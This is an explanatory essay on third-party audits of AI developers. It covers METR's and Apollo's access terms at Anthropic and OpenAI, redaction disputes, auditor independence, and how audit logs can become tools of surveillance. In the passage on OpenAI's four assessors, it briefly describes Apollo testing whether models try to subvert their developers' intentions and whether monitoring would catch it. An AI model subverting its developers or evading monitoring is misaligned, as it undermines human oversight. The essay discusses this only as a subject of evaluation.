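A developer does not always use the rights that its agreement with an auditor gives it. On 20 October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic did neither, although METR was quite critical. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) had been low in mid-July. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards, and doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading the unpublished version of the risk report, METR also had a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than it would have formed from the public version.

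SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed an earlier risk report, also subject to a veto. It received the report's full text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio broadly agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the danger from biological and chemical weapons. A review under a restrictive contract can evidently be thorough when the company cooperates, but readers have no assurance that the company will cooperate next time.

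### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the task, assessors can see model checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers and engineers responsible.

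Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has a team of six for four months. It will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Because Apollo is testing stated claims, its work is the closest of the four to an audit in the strict sense.

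METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and OpenAI also intends it to test OpenAI's monitoring systems. Transluce, another research organisation, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

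Goodfire's role is hard to describe as an audit. It will publish some of its findings, but its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the company down. An organisation in that position can do useful safety work, but outsiders have less reason to treat its conclusions as independent.

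Under Apollo's published terms, OpenAI keeps some control over the assessment. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically hard to provide, risky for security or commercially valuable, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. It may also redact confidential evidence from Apollo's two reports, but again not merely because the evidence is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

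The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs prove it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit because engineers can misremember, but it also gives OpenAI considerable influence over whether Apollo can report facts known mainly from employees' memories.

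### Does OpenAI's access match an employee's?

In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use.

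Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before continuing the conversation. Employees therefore can't raise concerns with Apollo privately. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such access worked in practice, but he may also have a grievance over his dismissal.

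OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally.

The reply explains how the programme works but doesn't answer the complaint, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily letting capable assessors in, and that it has still not kept Altman's promise. Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to that promise, although OpenAI lets assessors see source code, while Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture.

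| | Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | 18 September 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| **Access** | Employee-level access is the aim; more limited than METR's as of October | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records, depending on the task |
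| **Contact with staff** | Direct conversations are part of the plan | Anthropic encourages staff to speak openly | Apollo speaks to approved staff only; critics say two of the four have no contact |
| **Funding** | Anthropic pays | METR uses its own funds | METR takes no payment; no terms reported for the others |
| **Publication** | More limited rights than METR's | No veto; redactions in agreed categories, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |
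| **Length** | Investment planned over five years; no term reported for the evaluation | No fixed term reported | Four months for Apollo; no terms reported for the others |

None of these arrangements, as announced, gives the white-box access to every model that an AAL-3 audit would need.

### A test case: METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could make dangerous abilities appear suddenly. METR saw a great deal, but Anthropic controlled what METR could make public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that from 12 August to 29 October METR's staff examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. The study was separate from the embedded programme and ran under different terms.

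METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

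In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because employees gave them little thought and partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that the index may overstate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

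Inside access changed the estimate of the acceleration. A document Anthropic had published with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have claimed that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump.

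But the public could follow only part of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow future progress. METR said it had seen no sign of important bottlenecks over the next 12 months but lacked confidence in this conclusion, so readers had good reason to want the details.

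METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose how far they depended on redacted material. It added a table of the key evidence that marked what it could and couldn't discuss, according to the German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. That judgement is harder to trust because METR's researchers disagreed on some points, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

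Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

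This reason is plausible but also convenient, because the passages that might help a competitor are the same ones a critic would need. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, but it's unclear whether disclosure would have helped or hurt it commercially, since news of rapid progress might both attract investors and alarm regulators. A second independent team could resolve part of the doubt by reading the unredacted evidence and reporting whether it agreed with METR. That would keep the secrets from competitors, but more people would have read them.

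### What the law requires

Most of the 2026 agreements rest on promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and courts can't enforce it. A company that has made several promises can also choose to be judged by the least demanding one. When OpenAI announced the November assessments, it cited the accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention Altman's earlier, more demanding pledge.

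California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, is legally binding but, as enacted in 2025, doesn't require large developers to bring in an outside auditor. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that none were.

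In the European Union, a company has much less choice about who examines it. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can itself evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot. It can do so if the company's documents aren't enough to show whether it is obeying the law, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

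The act also limits what officials may do with the evidence. They must keep it confidential, with particular care for trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. If the evidence includes someone's words, this deletion duty limits how long the record lasts and makes reuse harder to justify.

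The EU's confidentiality rules create a milder version of the problem with METR's study. The Commission can see evidence that a company would never publish, but the public may still have to trust the Commission's account of it. The main improvement is that the company no longer has the final say on who examines it.

### What happens when the company pays

An auditor that depends on a company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient this year, even if nobody offers a bribe. A firm known for harsh reports may lose clients to other firms, and its staff will understand this without being told.

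The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

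The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the central fund. It is also easier to repeat a measurement taken at a chimney than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developers. But the experiment is strong evidence that who appoints and pays an auditor can affect the findings, and that better auditing can change what companies do.

Pooled funding would apply the same idea to AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, and someone else would choose the auditor. Anthropic says that in the long term audits should be paid for from pooled or government funds, and 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly because neither yet exists for this purpose. A pool would weaken the link between a lenient report and the next contract only if developers couldn't influence the choice of auditor.

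METR charges no fees. It is funded by donations and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The companies METR evaluates also give it free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company could threaten to withdraw that access, and losing it may matter as much to a research organisation as losing a fee does to a consulting firm.

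Cooling-off periods address such ties by requiring a gap between working for a company and auditing it. The EU already applies one to audits of very large online platforms under its Digital Services Act. An auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the year before the audit, must promise not to do so in the year after it, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It also can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Cooling-off periods are harder to apply to AI because few people understand the most advanced systems, and many of those people have worked with the companies that build them. A strict rule might have excluded Apollo, which had already done research with OpenAI.

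Public auditors don't need to win clients, and a government can give them legal powers of access. But public funding alone doesn't guarantee access. AISI, which is publicly funded, couldn't test the final version of GPT-5.5. Governments also have their own interests, and one that hopes to use a powerful model may prefer not to hear that it's unsafe. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, which is a reasonable worry whether those organisations are public or private.

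The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues proposed could withdraw accreditation from firms that let clients influence their reports, and could set minimum terms that clients can't negotiate away. The day before Anthropic announced its October agreement, METR proposed some terms that could serve as these minimums, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A company can avoid private interviews by hiring an auditor who doesn't insist on them, but it couldn't if all auditors had to.

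### Evidence that publishing an audit can work

One of the clearest examples of an AI audit changing products dates from 2017, when the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. She and Timnit Gebru published the results in 2018. Using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, they found that all three products made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men.

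Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions of their software, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen sharply.

| Product | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
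| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos are a rough comparison because the first audit did not cover them. Their high error rates in 2018 suggest that the whole industry had not improved on its own, and that public criticism pushed the companies named in the first audit to act. The comparison is limited because nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's products on the same photographs in 2017. The named companies also knew what kind of pictures to expect the second time, and might have improved more on official portraits than on ordinary photographs.

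The researchers did not need the companies' permission. They could use the products as customers did, with photographs of public figures and no access to anyone's private records, and they named the companies when they published the results. This method works when a fault is visible from outside and embarrassing enough for a company to repair. An outsider with test photographs could not have discovered how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving, or whether an engineer had switched off a deletion program in March.

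## How audit evidence becomes a means of watching people

A log kept for an audit can name the engineer who switched off a deletion program. The log may still exist two years later, after the audit has ended, and a manager deciding whom to promote may be able to open it.

Reuse means using an audit's data or equipment for a purpose other than the audit's own. It usually develops as people record an activity, keep the record, link it to a person, make it searchable and pass it on. They usually have a sensible reason for each step and seldom start with a plan to spy on anyone.

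### From a filter log to a police file

Suppose our chatbot company hires an auditor to measure how often its weapons filter fails. The company has kept no record of what the filter blocked, so it starts saving every request with the filter's decision. Its own staff can now look up what users asked. The company could instead save only a count of all requests and a random sample of 3,000, which would be enough for a good estimate of the failure rate.

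The auditor plans to return in a year to see whether the filter has improved, so the company keeps the log until then. During that year, courts, police forces and regulators can demand the log, which they could not do if the company had deleted it. A fixed deletion date would limit their access, but only if the company sticks to it, and a court can suspend the deletion.

At first the audit log contains no names. Then an engineer suspects that a few persistent users cause half of the failures, and adds account numbers to check. An account number can be traced to an email address and often to a bank card, so anyone with both the log and the customer database can identify the users. The company could instead use random labels and have someone outside the audit keep the list that matches labels to accounts.

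Reading a year of chats one by one is impractical, so the auditor asks for a search tool. Anyone with a login can then search for a neighbour's name as easily as for the name of a poison. US prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, used an AI tool meant for staff to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. They also charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. A company can restrict a tool to approved searches and log each one, but someone other than the people searching has to read the log.

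Finally, somebody passes the log on. The police may ask for it, an opposing lawyer may demand it, or the company may go bankrupt and sell it with its other assets. The new holder gains whatever power the log gives, and the company can't take it back. An auditor can reduce this risk by working on the company's machines and leaving without a copy. A contract can also forbid other uses, though it won't bind a court.

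The strongest protection is not to record people's data in the first place, since nobody can demand a record that never existed. But a company that records very little is hard to audit, and one that deletes records early may be deleting evidence against itself.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A copyright lawsuit has already forced a developer to keep and hand over users' chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its journalism without permission. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. OpenAI's policy had been to erase a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. Until the duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, the chats that most users deleted stayed on OpenAI's servers.

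The plaintiffs also wanted to read some of what OpenAI had kept. They first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, about 0.5% of its stored logs (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this in November, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Wang found that even unrelated chats could help show whether ChatGPT competes with the newspapers. That question bears on OpenAI's defence of fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission.

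Each of the 20 million items is a whole conversation. According to the French article *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI*, OpenAI said that seeing a conversation rather than a single exchange was like hearing an entire private discussion rather than a five-second clip. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but he thought the reduced sample size, OpenAI's removal of identifying details, and a court order governing how the parties handle evidence protected it well enough. He also noted that ChatGPT's users had chosen to send their words to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones are tapped.

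These protections are substantial. A newspaper's lawyers have little reason to care who asked ChatGPT about a rash, though a spouse's lawyer in a divorce might care a great deal. Even with names removed, a rare illness, a job and a home town can together identify a user.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denied breaking any preservation order, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. The penalty could include barring OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence. The two sides were still waiting in November for a ruling on the copyright question, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government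 included, against New York Times*.

A court can demand a log that a company kept for its auditor, just as it can demand any other log. A developer therefore can't guarantee users that only its auditor will see what it records.

### When a developer tells the police

Under the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a developer can also pass on chats without a court order if it reasonably believes that somebody is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. De Mello Barreto (2025) noted in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that AI companies could therefore warn the authorities about a serious threat but had no clear duty to do so.

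In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that when its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may tell the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

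A company can also keep a record longer because it suspects misuse. Under the consumer rules Anthropic introduced in autumn 2025, it normally keeps chats for 30 days, or for up to five years if the user has agreed to their use in training. It can keep a chat that its systems flag as breaking its rules for up to two years, and the score that led to the flag for up to seven. If the systems wrongly flag a novelist's question about poison, Anthropic may therefore keep a record of it long after it would have deleted an ordinary chat.

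Companies are also under pressure to report more people to the police. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June. It had considered telling the Canadian police, but decided the chats did not show an imminent threat. OpenAI later said it would refer such cases more readily. Companies have more to fear from reporting too few people than too many, because the public hears when a company failed to report someone who later killed, but rarely hears about a harmless person whom the police visited by mistake.

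An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its referral policy needs to see both the cases the developer reported and the cases it didn't. The auditor may then find a threat that the developer missed. The contract should specify what happens in that case, because users never agreed to let an auditor decide alone whether to call the police.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

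Employees leave records when they cooperate with an auditor, and their employer may read those records for purposes other than the audit. OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three employees for mishandling sensitive information, as Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported. They were Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe).

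The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story that Mint republished as *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. A news site had published a story about the internal design of OpenAI's models, and the company suspected the three of discussing that design with an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. On some of the phones, security officers found chats with him on the messaging app Signal that were set to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

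METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face records. Korbak said he had messaged Greenblatt on both Signal and OpenAI's own messaging system. Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable. Greenblatt denied leaking anything to the news site, and all three employees denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

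Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contacts with safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he heard that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". In *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, the two told Roose and Newton (2026) that the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

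OpenAI rejected this. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' published letter, and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. It also told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

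Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The arrest of Alfozan less than two weeks later suggests that the company did have grounds to worry about insiders. It's unclear whether investigators used any record from the METR inquiry itself. But for at least one of the three, talking to the auditor was part of the job, and private messages with someone working for that auditor became evidence in a leak investigation.

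Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. Employees who have heard about the phone searches may well fear those too, though he did not describe that fear. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that staff would be too afraid "to tell the auditors what's really going on". If she is right, the investigation damaged future audits even if it was justified.

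*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* called such rules a key early test of whether OpenAI wanted to repair the damage. The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo in November are at least clear, but they mostly limit Apollo to staff whom OpenAI has approved, so the company knows who is likely to have talked. Employees would be safer if the auditor held the list of interviews, and if a company needed an independent person's approval before using contact with an auditor as evidence against someone.

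### Fairness audits need sensitive data

An audit for discrimination often has to start by collecting information that the developer would be better off not having. Suppose a hiring program shortlists 300 of 1,000 applicants. An auditor can't tell from those totals whether the program treats black applicants fairly, but can compare selection rates if the applicants' race is known. If the program chose 270 of 800 white applicants and 30 of 200 black applicants, the rates are about 34% and 15%. That gap is a good reason to look further, though it doesn't prove discrimination.

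Deleting everyone's race from the files would hide the gap without closing it. The program could still pick up race from postcodes or schools, and the auditor could no longer notice. The same applies to sex, disability and health.

*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes the risks of collecting demographic data. For individuals, a leak could reveal their sexuality or illness, a form may put them in the wrong category, and an organisation may use their answers in ways they didn't expect. Whole groups are also at risk, because a company or state can justify monitoring a minority more closely as a way to treat it fairly, and whoever designs the categories decides who belongs to the group and what counts as unfair treatment.

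Collecting only group totals does not always remove the second kind of risk. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by city block. The counts contained no names, but they helped the army find Japanese Americans and send them to camps.

*You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) describes a similar problem in computer vision. A person is "seen" when a developer collects and uses pictures of them, and "mis-seen" when the finished system works badly on them. The audits of commercial face software described earlier found that darker-skinned women were badly mis-seen. But a company that corrects such errors in a face-recognition product also makes it better at picking those women out of a crowd, which may not benefit them.

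Some studies avoid the worst of this surveillance. Since 2013, institutions in Boston have contributed pay data to a recurring study of racial and gender gaps. According to Yew and colleagues, the researchers work only with aggregate results, and the contributors know in advance which data the study will use and what it will calculate. Yew and colleagues consider the study a good use of techniques that they say can also extend surveillance.

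The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets similar conditions for high-risk systems. A developer may process sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data isn't sufficient, but must not share it with others and must delete it once the bias is corrected. These conditions suit a single audit better than continuous monitoring, because a developer checking whether the bias has returned will need the data again.

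### Cheap readers and false alarms

Surveillance used to need many people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of some 16 million, and still depended on informants. Most people's letters and calls stayed private partly because nobody had time to read or listen to them.

AI removes much of this protection. Reading all 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times sample, at two minutes each, would take about 330 people a year. If the average conversation is 2,000 tokens long and a small AI model costs 25 cents per million tokens, the model could read the whole sample for about $10,000. METR's investigators needed AI to read through the Hugging Face transcripts, and a police force could use the same kind of software on citizens' messages.

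AI readers also make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more when the AI reads everything. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and a program checks each one once a week for signs that they are planning an attack. Suppose also that one user in a million is planning one. The program catches 95% of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be an excellent result for such a vague task.

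There are 1,200 real threats, and the program finds about 1,100 of them. It also flags about 1.2 million people who are planning nothing. If *p* is the share of users who are real threats, *d* the share of threats that the program detects and *f* the rate of false alarms, the share of flags that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

which comes to just under 0.1%, or about one flag in a thousand.

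The company could have people check the flags. At ten minutes per flag, this would take 200,000 hours a week, which would require 5,000 full-time reviewers to read the private conversations of people who are almost all innocent. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed just 1% of the false alarms, they would report 12,000 innocent people to the police each week, about ten for every real threat.

The result changes if the company already has other reasons to suspect the people it checks. Suppose it runs the same program on 12,000 accounts that earlier evidence has linked to weapons purchases, and one in 100 of those users is a real threat. The program now finds 114 of the 120 threats and wrongly flags about 12 people. Most of its flags are now correct because the company chose a group in which threats are more common, not because the program became more accurate.

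An audit that only measures the program's accuracy would miss this difference. The auditor also has to ask whom the company checks, how rare real threats are among them, and what happens to the people who are flagged.

### The dispute over scanning everyone

Security researchers had a similar argument about phones. In 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to iCloud. This is client-side scanning, in which software examines material on the user's device before encryption can hide it. Apple presented the plan as a way to find illegal images without looking at anyone's other pictures.

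*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued that such scanning is mass surveillance even if the software works as designed, because it searches everybody's property without any reason to suspect them. The paper put particular emphasis on the risk that the scanning would later be expanded. The list of forbidden images has to be secret, so users can't check what is on it. Whoever controls the list can add political posters or religious texts, and a government that knows the system exists can demand such additions. Criminals could alter their images slightly to escape detection, or send an innocent person a picture designed to set off an alarm. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

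The objection applies quite well to AI. A chatbot company that checks every message for weapons requests has built a general system for searching messages, and it could look for union organisers instead by changing a few lines of instructions. An auditor who requires such checks may be helping to build that system.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that it doesn't have to work this way. De Mello Barreto suggests that automated systems could scan only for specific signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon. The law could forbid companies to hand over unflagged chats in bulk and require deletion after a fixed period. It could also bar the police from using what they find to pursue lesser crimes. Independent boards would check whether the search was being widened, and users could sue over improper access.

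These safeguards would help, but they limit only what the auditor searches for, and everyone is still searched. *Bugs in Our Pockets* warns about this kind of system, in which everyone is scanned for something terrible and the definition of "terrible" can grow. The reply is stronger if the check covers only certain people or a small random sample and leaves a record of each search. The auditor then leaves most users' messages unread, and an outsider can see from the record whether the searches have spread.

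Monitoring also suits chatbots better than phones, because an ordinary chatbot already has to process the user's words on the provider's computers, whereas Apple's plan would have searched material on the user's own device. De Mello Barreto points out, however, that AI companies could shift to models that run on users' devices or compute on encrypted text, and either would put conversations beyond the provider's reach. Heavy monitoring may push users towards such models, probably starting with those who have most to hide.

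### What American and European law limits

In the United States, the main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable government searches. Since 1967 courts have asked whether the government intruded on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in two cases in the 1970s, people generally lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to somebody else, such as a bank. On a simple reading, that includes any secret a person types into a chatbot.

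Courts have since moved away from the simple reading. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that emails deserve more protection than ordinary business records, even when a provider stores them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to phone companies' records of where people's phones had been. De Mello Barreto draws three questions from that case: how much the information reveals about someone's life, how much of it there is, and whether people can avoid creating it.

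The case for protecting chatbot conversations is strong on the first question, because people tell chatbots things that could only be guessed from a location record. The volume of these conversations is also growing fast. The case is weakest on the third question, because users still choose what to type, which was part of Judge Stein's reasoning about the ChatGPT logs. It will become stronger on that question if people can't do their jobs without AI.

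The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by companies acting for themselves. US law requires online services to report child abuse images that they find but doesn't require them to look for them. One appeals court accepted this arrangement because companies remained free not to search. If a law forced AI developers to let auditors read chats and report crimes, a court might decide that the auditors were searching on the government's behalf. A law that only required developers to report what they found would avoid this, but some developers might then look less.

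Bank records offer a precedent for making companies keep evidence. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to record customers' identities and transactions, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. According to de Mello Barreto, the court relied on three features of the act: officials needed legal process to see the records, the duty covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear link to fighting crime. An audit law could copy these features, though a court might require stronger safeguards for conversations than for bank statements.

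European law puts more limits on the company itself. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later process it in ways incompatible with them, a principle called purpose limitation. To judge whether a new use is compatible, the organisation considers how closely the purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the people concerned. The regulation also limits how long organisations may keep data that identifies people.

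Suppose our chatbot company collects filter logs for an audit. Using them to repair the filter is probably compatible with that purpose, but using them to decide which employee to dismiss, or selling them to an insurer, almost certainly isn't. The company could try to escape the rule by describing the original purpose as "safety and security", but regulators expect a more specific purpose.

The European rule also has exceptions, because governments can pass laws that restrict it for criminal investigations or national security if the restrictions are necessary and proportionate. So the rule protects users well from prying by a developer but less well from prying by a state, which can imprison them.

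### Audits that keep watch on the watchers

An audit can also reduce surveillance. If a police force says that it doesn't use face recognition on protesters, an auditor can check which searches its officers ran, when, and for what stated reason. This check needs a record of the officers' behaviour, but unlike most monitoring, it exposes people who hold power over others.

In one example from American intelligence oversight, a court opinion that the US government released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a database of intercepted messages. Some of the searches were for people arrested during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Justice Department officials could find such searches because the system recorded them. These officials belonged to the same department as the FBI, but a third-party auditor with the same record could have done the same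 work.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense raised the question of how to stop a government from using AI this way. In February, the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March.

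The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the law left a gap. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as surveillance, since a buyer of lawfully sold records may not think of itself as spying.

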